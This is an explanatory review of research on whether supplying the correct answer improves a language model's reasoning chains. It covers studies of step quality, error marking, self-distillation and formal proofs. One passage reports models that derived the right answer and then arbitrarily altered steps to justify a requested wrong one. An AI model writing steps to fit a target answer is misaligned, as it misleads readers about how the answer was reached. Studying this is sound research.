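# Does giving a language model the correct answer improve its reasoning?

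## What does it mean to give a model the answer?

A language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, can answer a question correctly through wrong reasoning. One can try to fix this by putting the correct answer in the prompt, the text the model works from, and asking only for the reasoning, but the reasoning generally does not improve. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tried this on four models and found no consistent gain in the quality of the steps.

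Supplying the answer can help or harm a model's reasoning. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) cut off a small model's failed attempts partway and had the same model continue from there. It reached the correct answer in 37% of continuations when it worked alone, and in 61% when its prompt also included the bare answer. But training a model on reasoning written with the answer in view can harm its performance. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on such reasoning and another on reasoning written without the answer. On 500 competition mathematics problems, with no answers supplied, the first copy scored 78.9% and the second 95.1%.

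Three claims each need their own evidence: that a model outputs the right answer, that it writes sound steps, and that it can later solve such problems without help.

### Chains, labels and steps

When given a problem in arithmetic or logic, a model usually writes several steps before its final answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, a chain or a trace. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced prompting for it in 2022, and it raised scores on multi-step problems, sometimes by a lot. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) defines a step as anything, correct or not, that moves toward the answer and that the question does not already state, such as a calculation, a deduction or a combination of facts.

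The label, or gold answer, is the known correct final answer to a question. It may be a number, a multiple-choice option or, in a logic exercise, the verdict "proved" or "disproved". Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's last answer matches the label. It is popular because a short program can compute it without anyone reading the chain of reasoning, but ignoring the chain also makes it a crude measure. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) points out that a chain with an error only in its last step scores zero, while a faulty or incomplete chain that reaches the right answer gets full marks.

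This score does not measure step quality, meaning how valid and how necessary the individual steps are, and whether together they suffice for the conclusion. Ling and colleagues distinguish steps that are wrong from chains whose steps are each acceptable but badly organised, with some missing or too many. One of their examples of bad organisation asks for the largest two-digit number N such that N, 4N and 5N all become prime when their digits are reversed. The model's answer, 79, is right and its arithmetic is sound, but it spends nineteen steps trying numbers from 99 down to 80, none of which could have worked. For any N in that range, 5N is between 400 and 495, so the reversed number ends in 4 and cannot be prime. The model had noted in its second step that the reversal of 5N must not end in 4, but it did not use this to rule those numbers out.

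*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes two ways to test whether a model's answer depends on a step: deleting the step to see whether the answer changes, and showing the model only that step to see whether it recovers the answer. On five of six tasks, necessity measured by deletion was 74–88% for OpenAI's o4-mini. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, it was at most 15% on every task, although the model's accuracy was 86–96%. A model can therefore be highly accurate even when its written steps contribute very little. The tests measure whether a model relies on its written steps, not whether those steps are valid, since a model can rely on a bad step.

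### The case of the TS Leda

A logic problem that Ling and colleagues work through shows how a right label and a wrong step can sit in the same chain. The model receives six facts:

1. TS Leda was a good passenger and cargo vessel.
2. TS Leda was a Norwegian vessel with stabilizers.
3. Only ships with powerful steam turbine engines have stabilizers.
4. A good passenger or cargo vessel must be quiet and good at sea.
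5. Some quiet, seaworthy ships have powerful steam turbine engines.
6. Vessels are ships.

The hypothesis is that TS Leda was not a Norwegian vessel, and the label is DISPROVED. Fact 2 is enough to show it.

The model takes a longer route. In steps 1 and 2 it validly concludes from Facts 1 and 4 that TS Leda was quiet and good at sea. In step 3 it concludes from Fact 5 that TS Leda had powerful steam turbine engines. This is a quantifier error, because the model treats a claim about some ships as if it covered this one. Write Q for "quiet and good at sea" and E for "has the engines". Together, ∃x (Q(x) ∧ E(x)) and Q(Leda) imply nothing about E(Leda). In step 4 the model builds on the error, arguing that the ship could have had stabilizers because it had the engines. It doesn't go back to Fact 2 until step 5, and in step 6 it correctly outputs DISPROVED.

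The conclusion of step 3 happens to be true. TS Leda had stabilizers (Fact 2), and only ships with the engines have stabilizers (Fact 3), so TS Leda had the engines. A checker who only compared each claim with the facts would pass step 3. To catch the mistake, the checker must test whether the claim follows from the grounds the model gave for it. The proof also does not need the step, because one can delete steps 1 to 4 and still refute the hypothesis. Ling and colleagues worry that a model trained on this chain would learn to treat the inference in step 3 as valid.

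How often a correct answer follows flawed reasoning depends heavily on the model, the task and what counts as a flaw. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored reasoning chains from three small models and counted those below a chosen threshold as flawed. By that standard, 50–69% of the models' correct answers followed flawed reasoning. *GRACE* (2026) instead looked at chains with at least one step unfaithful to the source text and found that 49.5% of them still reached the correct answer.

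Stronger models seem to do better. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three leading models to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error, but the argument supporting the answer failed in only two. The other errors were exploratory missteps or slips that the model later corrected, false side claims, or miscalculations that did not affect the result. The claim about TS Leda's engines is a side claim of this sort. So solutions with right answers fairly often contain wrong steps, but in strong models the answer may rarely depend on them, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

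### Why accuracy stops measuring reasoning

When a model sees only the question, a correct answer is at least some evidence of sound reasoning, because the model is unlikely to reach an answer like 79 by accident. Putting 79 in the prompt removes that evidence. Lee and colleagues write the distribution of reasoning chains c as P(c | q) when the model sees only the question q, and as P(c | q, a) when it also sees the answer a. Final-answer accuracy counts the chains that end in a, so a model that is given a can score 100% whatever its steps are, as long as its last line repeats a.

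Developers often prepare training data with a correctness filter, which keeps only the reasoning chains whose final answer matches the label. Giving the model the label undermines this safeguard, because chains written to reach the label pass the filter whether or not their reasoning is good.

The clearest demonstration comes from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), which gave models a student's incorrect answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. Models repeatedly solved the problem correctly first, then changed a step to reach the target. In one case, the model derived the correct answer, 18, then arbitrarily revised the computation to get 36. In another, it found the correct answer, 10, then made an unjustified subtraction to get 4. If a model can reach a wrong number on request, a correct answer produced on request is poor evidence that the steps are sound.

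Earlier research on machine-written explanations had a similar problem. *RORA* (2024) describes label leakage, in which an explanation restates or paraphrases the label, so a scoring model can get the label directly from the explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) tests for this by checking whether a second model can predict the answer from the explanation without the question. An explanation that leaks the label can still be good, but a high score for it may reflect the leak rather than its quality. To show that supplying the answer improves reasoning, then, someone has to score the steps with a method that doesn't give them a higher score just for revealing the label.

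### Writing, checking and training

The evidence concerns three uses of a supplied answer. The most direct is to show the model the answer before it writes a chain of reasoning. In their tests, Ling and colleagues added one line to the prompt giving the correct answer and kept the same request for numbered steps. A chain written this way is answer-conditioned, while one written from the question alone is answer-blind. Answer-conditioning risks rationalization, where the model writes steps to justify the answer it was given instead of deriving it.

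A model can also use the answer to check an existing chain of reasoning and identify which steps are wrong. The answer helps with part of this job, because a chain that ends in the wrong place must contain a mistake or a gap. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well comparing final answers works by itself. Of their 237 solutions, 107 contained an error, 83 with a wrong final answer and 24 with a right one. A rule that flags every solution whose final answer differs from the certified answer catches all 83, misses all 24 and raises no false alarm on the 130 clean solutions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed, is (83/107 + 1)/2, or 0.888. Eight models that read the solutions with the certified answer averaged 0.796. Having the answer raised their detection of errors by about 30 percentage points where the final answer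 was wrong, but there was no evidence that it helped on the 24 faulty solutions with a right answer.

Developers may fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) on answer-conditioned chains, although the model will later have to solve problems without being given the answer. The self-taught reasoner, a method from 2022, does this for problems the model could not solve at first. It supplies the answer as a hint, collects the resulting chains and adds the successful ones to the training data. The model that produces the training material is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student. Both may be copies of one model.

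The answer can also influence a student model's training when the student writes the training text without seeing the answer. In on-policy self-distillation, which Hossain and colleagues study, the student attempts the question on its own. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, is given the question and usually a full worked solution, not just the final answer. At each point in the student's attempt, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training pushes the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, which depend on information the student did not have.

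A prompt can also contain answers to other questions. Users often put a few worked examples before their question, and the labels on those examples don't reveal its answer. Early work found that errors in the examples did surprisingly little harm. Sewon Min and colleagues showed in 2022 that random labels reduced performance only marginally on some tasks. When Wang and colleagues put invalid reasoning into every example, a model still scored 39.5% on grade-school word problems, against 48.5% with valid reasoning and 15.4% with none. Later work suggests that the effect of examples depends on their number and the kind of model. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found little effect from false answers or false steps in four or five examples, but with forty such examples accuracy fell by about half on word problems and date questions. For models trained to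 reason at length, even good examples can hurt. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured drops of roughly 6–16% on a 2025 mathematics competition with one high-quality example and up to 35% with three, partly because the models copied steps from problems that only looked similar. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) found that showing wrong answers beside right ones, with no explanation, worked better than ordinary worked examples on average across seven models. These results don't show what a model does when it is given the answer to the question it has to solve.

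### The hypothesis under test

Ling and colleagues start from a natural guess, that models write bad reasoning steps because they are uncertain about the answer. If so, a model without the answer would follow more dead ends and accept more weak inferences than a model given it. Adding the correct answer to the prompt, while keeping the model and the question the same, should then improve the steps.

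The two worked examples suggest that having the correct answer is not enough to ensure good reasoning. A model that knew the answer was 79 could go straight to testing 79, but it would still have to rule out everything from 80 to 99. Knowing that the TS Leda hypothesis is DISPROVED gives no information about the ship's engines, so a model with that label in its prompt could still write the same step 3.

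Giving the model the answer removes uncertainty, but it also changes the task from finding an answer to justifying one. If the first change helps and the second hurts, the effects could cancel out, so an unchanged score would not by itself rule out uncertainty as a cause of flawed reasoning. From their results, Ling and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the flaws lie in the structure of the reasoning and not in uncertainty about the answer.

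## Are the steps better when the answer is in the prompt?

Showing a model the correct answer has not reliably improved its reasoning steps on the measures used so far. In tests by Ling and colleagues, models marked errors in finished solutions about as well with the answer as without it, and the reasoning chains they wrote scored about the same. But in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) found that human raters scored a model's explanations of labels in language-understanding tasks higher when the model had seen the correct label. The two teams scored different things, though, and their models had different error rates to begin with.

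### One extra line in the prompt

Ling and colleagues ran their comparison as a pilot study before testing their own method. The four models were OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, all lighter models built for speed and low cost. Each model marked which steps were valid in finished solutions to mathematics problems, and wrote its own reasoning chains for other problems. A program scored those chains.

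For the writing job, Ling and colleagues added a line to the prompt that read "Correct answer:" followed by the label. For the marking job, they added a line with the correct final answer and a phrase mentioning it in the opening instructions. They tested every item with and without the correct answer, so they could compare the two scores for each item.

### Marking errors in a finished solution

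The solutions came from the benchmark, or standard test set, in *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025). Song and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite correct step-by-step solutions to include specific kinds of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 items, and an average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and accepted more than 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable. The faults are hard to find. Human annotators scored 83.8 out of 100 on a sample, and the best of the 25 models they tested scored 68.8.

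Song and colleagues divide the items into three dimensions. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they don't hold, and false claims made with great confidence. Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements. It also includes some fully correct solutions, to check that a verifier accepts different routes to the same answer. Ling and colleagues drew 200 items from each dimension.

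A worked example in their prompt illustrates how the correct answer can show that a solution is wrong without showing where. The question is "What is 15% of 80?" Step 1 converts 15% to 0.15, step 2 computes 0.15 × 80 = 120, and step 3 concludes that the answer is 120. A verifier that has the correct answer, 12, can tell that there is a mistake. But if step 1 had converted 15% to 1.5, step 2 would have correctly computed 1.5 × 80 = 120, and the solution would have reached the same wrong answer with its first error in step 1 instead of step 2. Knowing that the answer is 12 doesn't distinguish these two cases. To find the error, the verifier has to check the conversion and the multiplication, which it could have done without the answer.

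Some faults don't change the final answer at all. By Song and colleagues' definition, one can remove a redundant step without affecting the correctness of the solution. False steps can be harmless to the ending too. One of their items asks for the product

(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8).

The solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). It then spends several steps on a formula for the sum of two sines, though the problem needs a product. It drops this approach and states the correct answer, 1/8, without deriving it. The benchmark counts eight of the sixteen steps as faulty, but the solution would pass a check of its final answer alone.

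The table gives each model's results over all three dimensions, first without the answer and then with it.

| Model | Sound steps passed | Faulty steps flagged | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 85% → 85% | 58% → 56% | 66% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 73% → 69% | 58% → 64% | 61% → 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% → 89% | 51% → 56% | 58% → 59% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 82% → 83% | 61% → 61% | 64% → 63% |

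The last column bears most directly on the 15% example, and the answer moved it by only one percentage point for any model.

Ling and colleagues tested each model on each dimension for a consistent difference between the two conditions. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Simplicity, where the combined score was 0.02 higher with the answer in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.012). This difference may well be due to chance. If the answer had no effect and the tests were independent, twelve tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). The answer alone should also help less with Simplicity than with the other dimensions, because redundant steps don't change the final answer.

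The combined score, however, is not very sensitive to error detection. It pools first-error accuracy with the share of all steps judged correctly and an F1 score for the sound steps, which balances how many sound steps the verifier passes against how many faulty ones it lets through. About 84% of the steps in the benchmark are sound, so a verifier that approved every step would score about 0.84 on step accuracy and 0.91 on F1, slightly above the best of the four models. Song and colleagues, who set out to measure error detection, include an F1 for the faulty steps in their main score. On that measure, supplying the answer changed the four models' results by between −0.01 and +0.04, so a better measure would probably not have revealed a large gain, though it might have revealed a small one. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each flagged 5 or 6 percentage points more of the faulty steps when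 they had the answer, but the significance tests did not include that rate.

With the answer in the prompt, GPT-5.4-nano caught more faulty steps but also flagged more sound ones. Sound steps greatly outnumber faulty ones, so on the benchmark's average counts, it wrongly rejected roughly three or four more sound steps for each additional faulty step it caught. The answer seems to have made the model more likely to flag any step, but not much better at telling sound steps from faulty ones.

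### Grading an answer and locating an error

A reference answer is far more useful for grading final answers. In their later experiments, Ling and colleagues graded mathematics problems with a program that converts the model's final answer and the reference answer to a standard form and checks whether they are equal. The grading uses no language model.

Having the correct answer helps somewhat in judging whether a solution contains an error. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, it clearly helped only with solutions that ended on the wrong answer. Judging by the PRMBench results, even a verifier with good reason to suspect a solution may be no better at finding the first bad step.

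Song and colleagues found a similar gap between judging steps and choosing correct answers in models that had no reference answer. They took seven models trained to score individual steps and had each one choose the best of eight solutions to a problem. How often the models chose solutions with correct answers was almost unrelated to their scores on PRMBench, which tests how well they identify bad steps (a correlation of −0.05). Math-Shepherd-7B scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below the 50 expected from random guessing, but it chose correct solutions 74.3% of the time, slightly more often than a model that scored 65.5. The correlation is weak evidence, because all seven models chose correctly between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time and their ranking could easily be noise. Still, a model that cannot reliably identify bad steps can choose correct answers about as often as the others.

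### Scoring the chains a model writes

In the pilot's other task, each model wrote reasoning chains for 125 problems from each of four datasets. CosmosQA and DROP ask questions about a passage, eSNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. The chains were then rated using a set of automatic scores that Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ROSCOE*.

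Most of these scores rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Write hᵢ for the embedding of step i and sⱼ for the embedding of sentence j in the problem. The alignment of a step with the problem is

align(hᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2,

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The formula finds the sentence most similar to the step and rescales the similarity to lie between 0 and 1.

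Ling and colleagues based their main comparison on four scores. Faithfulness is the average alignment over all steps, so a score of 0.82 means an average best similarity of 0.64. Step informativeness averages faithfulness with the same calculation in reverse, from each sentence of the problem to its closest step. Chain informativeness compares the whole chain with the whole problem. Grammar is the average probability that a step is grammatical, according to a separate classifier.

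None of the four directly tests whether a step follows from earlier ones. The incorrect "15% of 80 is 120" has almost the same words as the correct "15% of 80 is 12", and their embeddings may be almost the same. The bad inference about the engines of the TS Leda closely follows the wording of the facts it misuses, so it could easily get a high faithfulness score.

Golovneva and colleagues measured this weakness by corrupting correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. They used Somers' D, a correlation that is 0 when a score does not separate corrupted chains from intact ones and 1 when it separates them perfectly. With one standard embedding model, Somers' D for faithfulness reached only 0.06 when they changed a number at random and 0.05 when they changed an arithmetic operation. After they fine-tuned an embedding model on reasoning chains, including deliberately corrupted ones,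 the figures rose to 0.38 and 0.42. Agreement with human experts on real model output was moderate. On GSM8K, the embedding-based scores' highest correlations across all types of error ranged from 0.39 to 0.64, depending on the version.

A small change in such scores is therefore hard to interpret, and the changes in the pilot were very small. On eSNLI, supplying the answer made no significant difference for any model. On DROP, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score changed significantly, by −0.002. All four models' scores improved by 0.004 to 0.009 on CosmosQA and worsened by 0.003 to 0.010 on GSM8K.

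Ling and colleagues attribute most of the CosmosQA gain to copying. CosmosQA questions are multiple-choice, and ROSCOE compares each step with a text that includes the correct option. If a model repeats that option from its prompt, its steps become more similar to the text whether or not the reasoning improves. The individual scores fit this explanation. Faithfulness rose by 0.01 or 0.02 for each model, while the score that compares the chain as a whole stayed level or fell by 0.01.

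Copying could also contribute to the fall on GSM8K. The answer to a word problem is usually a number that isn't in the problem, so a chain that refers to that number more often may look less similar to the problem. Ling and colleagues did not test this.

Another set of ROSCOE scores on the same GSM8K chains suggests the opposite. These scores compare a chain with a human-written solution where one exists. One of them measures how well the chain matches the human solution at the step where the match is weakest, since a poor match may mean the model left something out. Supplying the answer improved this score for all four models, by 0.02 to 0.04, which is more than any of the declines in the main comparison. The chains may have omitted less, or a model that could see the answer may simply have matched the closing line of the human solution more closely. Like the others, this score measures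 similarity, so it cannot show whether the steps are valid.

The significance tests also treat related scores as independent. For each model and dataset, Ling and colleagues pooled the four scores for all 125 problems into one list of 500 differences and tested them as if they were independent. But the four scores for a problem describe the same chain, and three of them measure similarity to the same text. If all four always moved together, there would be only 125 independent observations, and the p-value for GPT-5.4-nano on GSM8K would rise from 0.030 to roughly 0.28. The real overlap must be smaller than that. Ling and colleagues defend the pooling because all the scores lie between 0 and 1, which addresses differences of scale but not this dependence. The dependence makes the significant results on CosmosQA and GSM8K less certain, but it does not undermine the finding that nothing changed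 by much.

### Are the flaws "structural"?

Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws are structural and don't come from uncertainty about the answer. That only follows if the models were uncertain before they saw the answer, because a model that would have found the right number anyway gains almost no information from seeing it. On GSM8K, the models probably weren't uncertain. Ling and colleagues left GSM8K out of their main experiments because both of their models already scored close to the maximum on it.

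The replacement datasets were much harder. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5.4-nano solved 33.7% of a sample from Omni-MATH and 44.1% of a sample from OlympiadBench, both collections of olympiad problems. Uncertainty about the answer is most likely to damage reasoning on hard problems like these, but Ling and colleagues did not test them with the answers supplied. They also did not separate the pilot items a model could solve alone from those it couldn't. If the answer helps only on items the model couldn't solve alone, averaging over both groups would dilute the effect.

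Ling and colleagues could also have checked validity more directly. Their main experiments include FLD, a set of computer-generated logic problems whose proofs list the premises behind every step. They used those proofs to test whether models could extract the links between steps, but the proofs could also have helped them check chains written with and without the label.

Ling and colleagues also use the word "structural" broadly, for every flaw in the chain, including single steps that are simply wrong. The inference about the TS Leda's engines, for example, would be invalid however the steps were arranged. The pilot removed only the uncertainty about the final answer, and a model that knows the answer can still be unsure about an intermediate step. The pilot's results support the narrower conclusion that a bare answer did not bring a large improvement for four light models on tasks that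 include some very easy ones.

Ling and colleagues' remedy, CRAFT, is based on the assumption that correct steps recur when a model attempts a problem several times, while mistakes tend to differ. The model first writes five chains, and a program removes steps whose vocabulary is unusual among the five. The model then turns each chain into a graph of which steps depend on which. The program merges the graphs and keeps the links with enough support across the chains. The model then writes a new chain one step at a time, following the merged graph. The process takes about 18 model calls per problem.

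CRAFT had the highest final-answer accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and its lead over the best alternative was statistically significant in five. On OlympiadBench, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 73.4% with CRAFT, 65.8% with the best alternative and 61.6% with ordinary prompting.

Agreement between chains explains only part of this. When Ling and colleagues ran CRAFT with a single starting chain, so that there were no other chains to agree with, GPT-5.4-nano scored 58.1% on OlympiadBench. The full version scored 60.6% in the same set of runs, and ordinary prompting had scored 44.1%. Most of the gain in this case seems to come from rebuilding a chain step by step with many more model calls. Rebuilding may fix the reasoning by organising it better, or it may just give the model more chances to detect a mistake.

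Ling and colleagues also report that CRAFT's chains beat ordinary ones on four ROSCOE scores in all eight combinations. But CRAFT prompts the model to state the relevant condition or rule in the problem's words before applying it. That instruction would make the chains more similar to the problem even if the inferences were no better.

Some versions of CRAFT give the model the conclusion that most of the chains reached, with an instruction to "generate reasoning that rigorously leads to this conclusion." Other versions present the majority answer as a hint that the model may reject. For one model on one logic dataset, a final rewrite also keeps the conclusion fixed. Ling and colleagues found that the correct answer did not improve reasoning, yet they sometimes give the model a majority answer that may be wrong. They acknowledge that consensus can amplify a mistake that many chains share.

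### When the label did improve explanations

Shi and colleagues wanted explanations for training models on Chinese language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing or what position a social media post takes. They first tested which prompt produced the best explanations from Hunyuan-turbo, Tencent's commercial model. One prompt contained only the task and the input. Another added the correct label. A third included the label and eight sample explanations, and a fourth included the label and written criteria for each possible label.

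Two annotators rated explanations from four datasets on a scale from 1 to 5 for conciseness, comprehensiveness (whether the explanation covers all the essential points), logical coherence, and faithfulness to the input and label. They also scored how varied the explanations were as a set.

Adding only the label to the prompt clearly improved the explanations. Without it, they were very brief and usually made a single point. Shi and colleagues describe them as low in comprehensiveness and coherence and very low in faithfulness. With the label, the explanations averaged 3.9 for comprehensiveness, 4.0 for coherence, 4.1 for faithfulness, 3.6 for conciseness and 4.5 for variety. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo received similar ratings with the same prompt. Adding sample explanations did not improve overall quality further and made the results longer and more alike. Adding label criteria improved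 comprehensiveness and faithfulness but made the explanations somewhat less concise and varied.

In one of their examples, translated from Chinese, the model must decide whether "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" match. Without the label, it writes that only the word order differs and that both questions ask for an explanation of the word, and it correctly answers that they match. With the label, it makes much the same argument in three numbered points. This version is more thorough, but the reasoning was already sound without the label.

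A wrong label had a very different effect. When told that the two questions did not match, the model observed that they had the same intent, speculated that some broader context might require more precise wording, and then concluded that they did not fully match. Shi and colleagues found such explanations redundant and incoherent. To clean their labels, they had three commercial models vote on each sample's label, kept the samples where the majority agreed with the original, and sent the rest for human review. They published only one worked example of a wrong label, but it closely resembles what models did when asked to reach a student's wrong answer.

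The scoring partly explains why Shi and colleagues could find a benefit where Ling and colleagues did not. Faithfulness includes agreement with the correct label, so an explanation that reaches the wrong label loses points. Supplying the label prevents most such errors, so the average score can rise even if the explanations that already reached the correct label get no better. Shi and colleagues say that these errors contributed to the low faithfulness of explanations generated without the label. On GSM8K, models rarely get the answer wrong, so supplying it could bring little improvement of this kind.

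The request also changed. The prompt without the label told the model to reason and then give its answer, while the prompt with the label asked for the reasoning that leads to that label. A model may write a fuller explanation simply because the second prompt asks only for an explanation. Ling and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the request the same.

The type of task probably matters less. Ling and colleagues also used language-understanding tasks, and found no change on eSNLI and a gain on CosmosQA that came mostly from copying. Human raters might still have noticed improvements in those chains that ROSCOE missed. A fairer test, which neither team ran, would keep the request fixed, use human raters, and compare only the items the model labelled correctly in both conditions.

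An earlier result is similarly ambiguous. In *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023) used one small model to predict the label and another to write an explanation from the question and that prediction. They then trained a single model on the combined output. Averaged over three datasets, its explanations scored 20.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written explanations. A single model trained repeatedly on its own output to produce labels and explanations together scored 15.1. The gain could come from letting the explainer see a label, but the method also changed other parts of the training, and the predicted labels could be wrong.

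High ratings also do not establish how useful explanations are for training. Shi and colleagues generated 252,507 explanations with the correct label in the prompt and fine-tuned models on them. One mid-sized model averaged 80.0 across five tasks when trained to write an explanation before its answer, and 88.5 when trained on labels alone. With another training method, which kept the explanations from outweighing the labels, it averaged 88.8. Shi and colleagues did not train a model on explanations written without the label, so their experiments cannot show whether the better-rated explanations were also better for training.

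## When does seeing the answer help a model reach it?

In some settings, giving a model the correct answer clearly increases the number of problems it gets right, even if it barely improves the reasoning steps. A model that continues from a failed attempt finishes correctly more often when it can see the answer. Models that write machine-checked proofs complete more of them when the problem statement contains the answer. A model that keeps retrying scores higher if someone uses the correct answer to decide when to stop it. Of these experiments, only those on proofs check the steps as well as the final answer.

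### Continuing from a failed attempt

Hossain and colleagues wanted to know when a teacher that sees the solution has an advantage over a student that doesn't. They collected solutions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had written during training, usually 200 per condition and at most one per problem. They cut each solution off after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length. The model as it stood before training then wrote four continuations from each cut, with different material in its prompt. A continuation counted as a recovery if the last boxed answer in the text matched the label. They also ran the test on a 4B model from the same family. These are the recovery rates for failed attempts:

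| Added to the prompt | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (student's prompt) | 37% | 50% |
| Empty space for a solution | 37% | 41% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% |
| Correct answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Worked solution, answer removed | 51% | 50% |
| Full worked solution | 77% | 67% |

Most of the failed attempts ran out of tokens (word fragments) before giving an answer. Over the whole training run, 62% of the 1.7B model's attempts failed this way, at a limit of 1,024 tokens, and only about 10% failed in any other way. The continuations could run for another 2,048 tokens, so the extra length alone may account for much of the 37%.

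Copying could account for all of the 61%. The line that Hossain and colleagues added read "The final answer is", followed by the answer in a box, and their scoring program looked for a box like that. A model could abandon its attempt, repeat the box and count as recovered, much as models seem to have repeated the supplied option on CosmosQA. Even if the model still solved the 37% it can solve alone, copying could produce the other 24 percentage points, which depend on the answer. The model evidently didn't copy every time, because it failed in 39% of continuations with the answer in its prompt.

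A direct test would be to put a wrong answer in the same line and count how often the model gave it as the final answer. Hossain and colleagues did not do this, but the worked solutions without the answer offer some indirect evidence. The figures in the table cover only problems where the answer did not appear elsewhere in the solution, so the model had no final answer to copy. The 1.7B model still recovered in 51% of continuations, which suggests that the written reasoning helped it. However, that figure is based on 69 problems, and sampling error alone could shift it by up to about 12 points either way. The 4B model did no better with these solutions than without them.

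The teacher's prompt with an empty space in place of the solution is probably a fairer baseline than the student's own prompt. The teacher's prompt turns on the model's "thinking" mode, which the student's prompt leaves off, and without a solution the 4B model did worse with the teacher's prompt than with the student's. Compared with the empty space, the bare answer added 24 points for the 1.7B model and 18 for the 4B model. The answer made very little difference on attempts that had originally succeeded, where the 1.7B model recovered in 95% of continuations on its own and 98% with the answer.

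### Proofs that a computer checks

A model can't succeed just by copying the answer if it also has to prove it and a computer checks the proof. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. A problem that asks for a number or a set can be stated in Lean with the answer included, so that the model writes only the proof, or with the answer left blank, so that the model has to supply both.

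In *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a competition problem. Triangle ABC has AB = BC, and I is the centre of its inscribed circle. The perimeters of ABC and AIC are in the ratio 125 to 6, and all sides of both triangles have whole-number lengths. The task is to find the smallest possible AB.

The answer is 245, and knowing it makes half of the proof easy. With AB = 245, one can look for a base that fits and find AC = 10 and AI = CI = 7. The perimeters are then 500 and 24, which are in the right ratio. The other half is to show that no smaller value of AB works. The conditions fix the triangle's shape, so AB, AC and AI must be the same whole-number multiple of 245, 10 and 7 respectively. Deriving this already gives the answer, and being told 245 does little to help find the derivation.

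For other problems, the proof is easy once the answer is known. One easy problem in *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a collection from the Putnam undergraduate competition, is to prove that every composite number ab can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 with positive integers x, y and z. Choosing x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 turns the expression into ab, and Lean's automatic tools can finish the proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. They kept the answers separate from the problem statements because finding the answer can be the hardest part.

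*Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of statement using Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model specialised in Lean proofs. The problems came from PutnamBench, *CombiBench* (100 combinatorics problems) and two older sets, miniF2F and FIMO. For the middle column below, a general model, GPT-OSS-120B, first worked out an answer in ordinary language and wrote it into the statement. For the last column, the prover had to fill both blanks itself. The prover had 32 tries at each problem.

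| Problems proved | Correct answer in statement | Answer from a general model | Prover finds answer too |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (660) | 43 | 36 | 23 |
| CombiBench (100) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| miniF2F (244) | 215 | 201 | 57 |
| FIMO (149) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first column isn't strictly comparable with the others for miniF2F and FIMO, because Liu and colleagues corrected some of the statements. One miniF2F problem is to find all solutions of an inequality. The original statement supplied the answer, a range, and required only a proof that every solution lies inside it. This also made the problem easier, because a prover did not have to show that every number in the range is a solution.

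The last two columns avoid this difficulty, and on miniF2F they differ greatly, at 201 and 57. But GPT-OSS-120B got all 197 missing answers right, so they were not hard to find. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to training. Provers are trained on statements that already contain the answer, so a statement with two blanks is unfamiliar. If so, the answer helped mainly by putting the problem in the form the prover was trained on.

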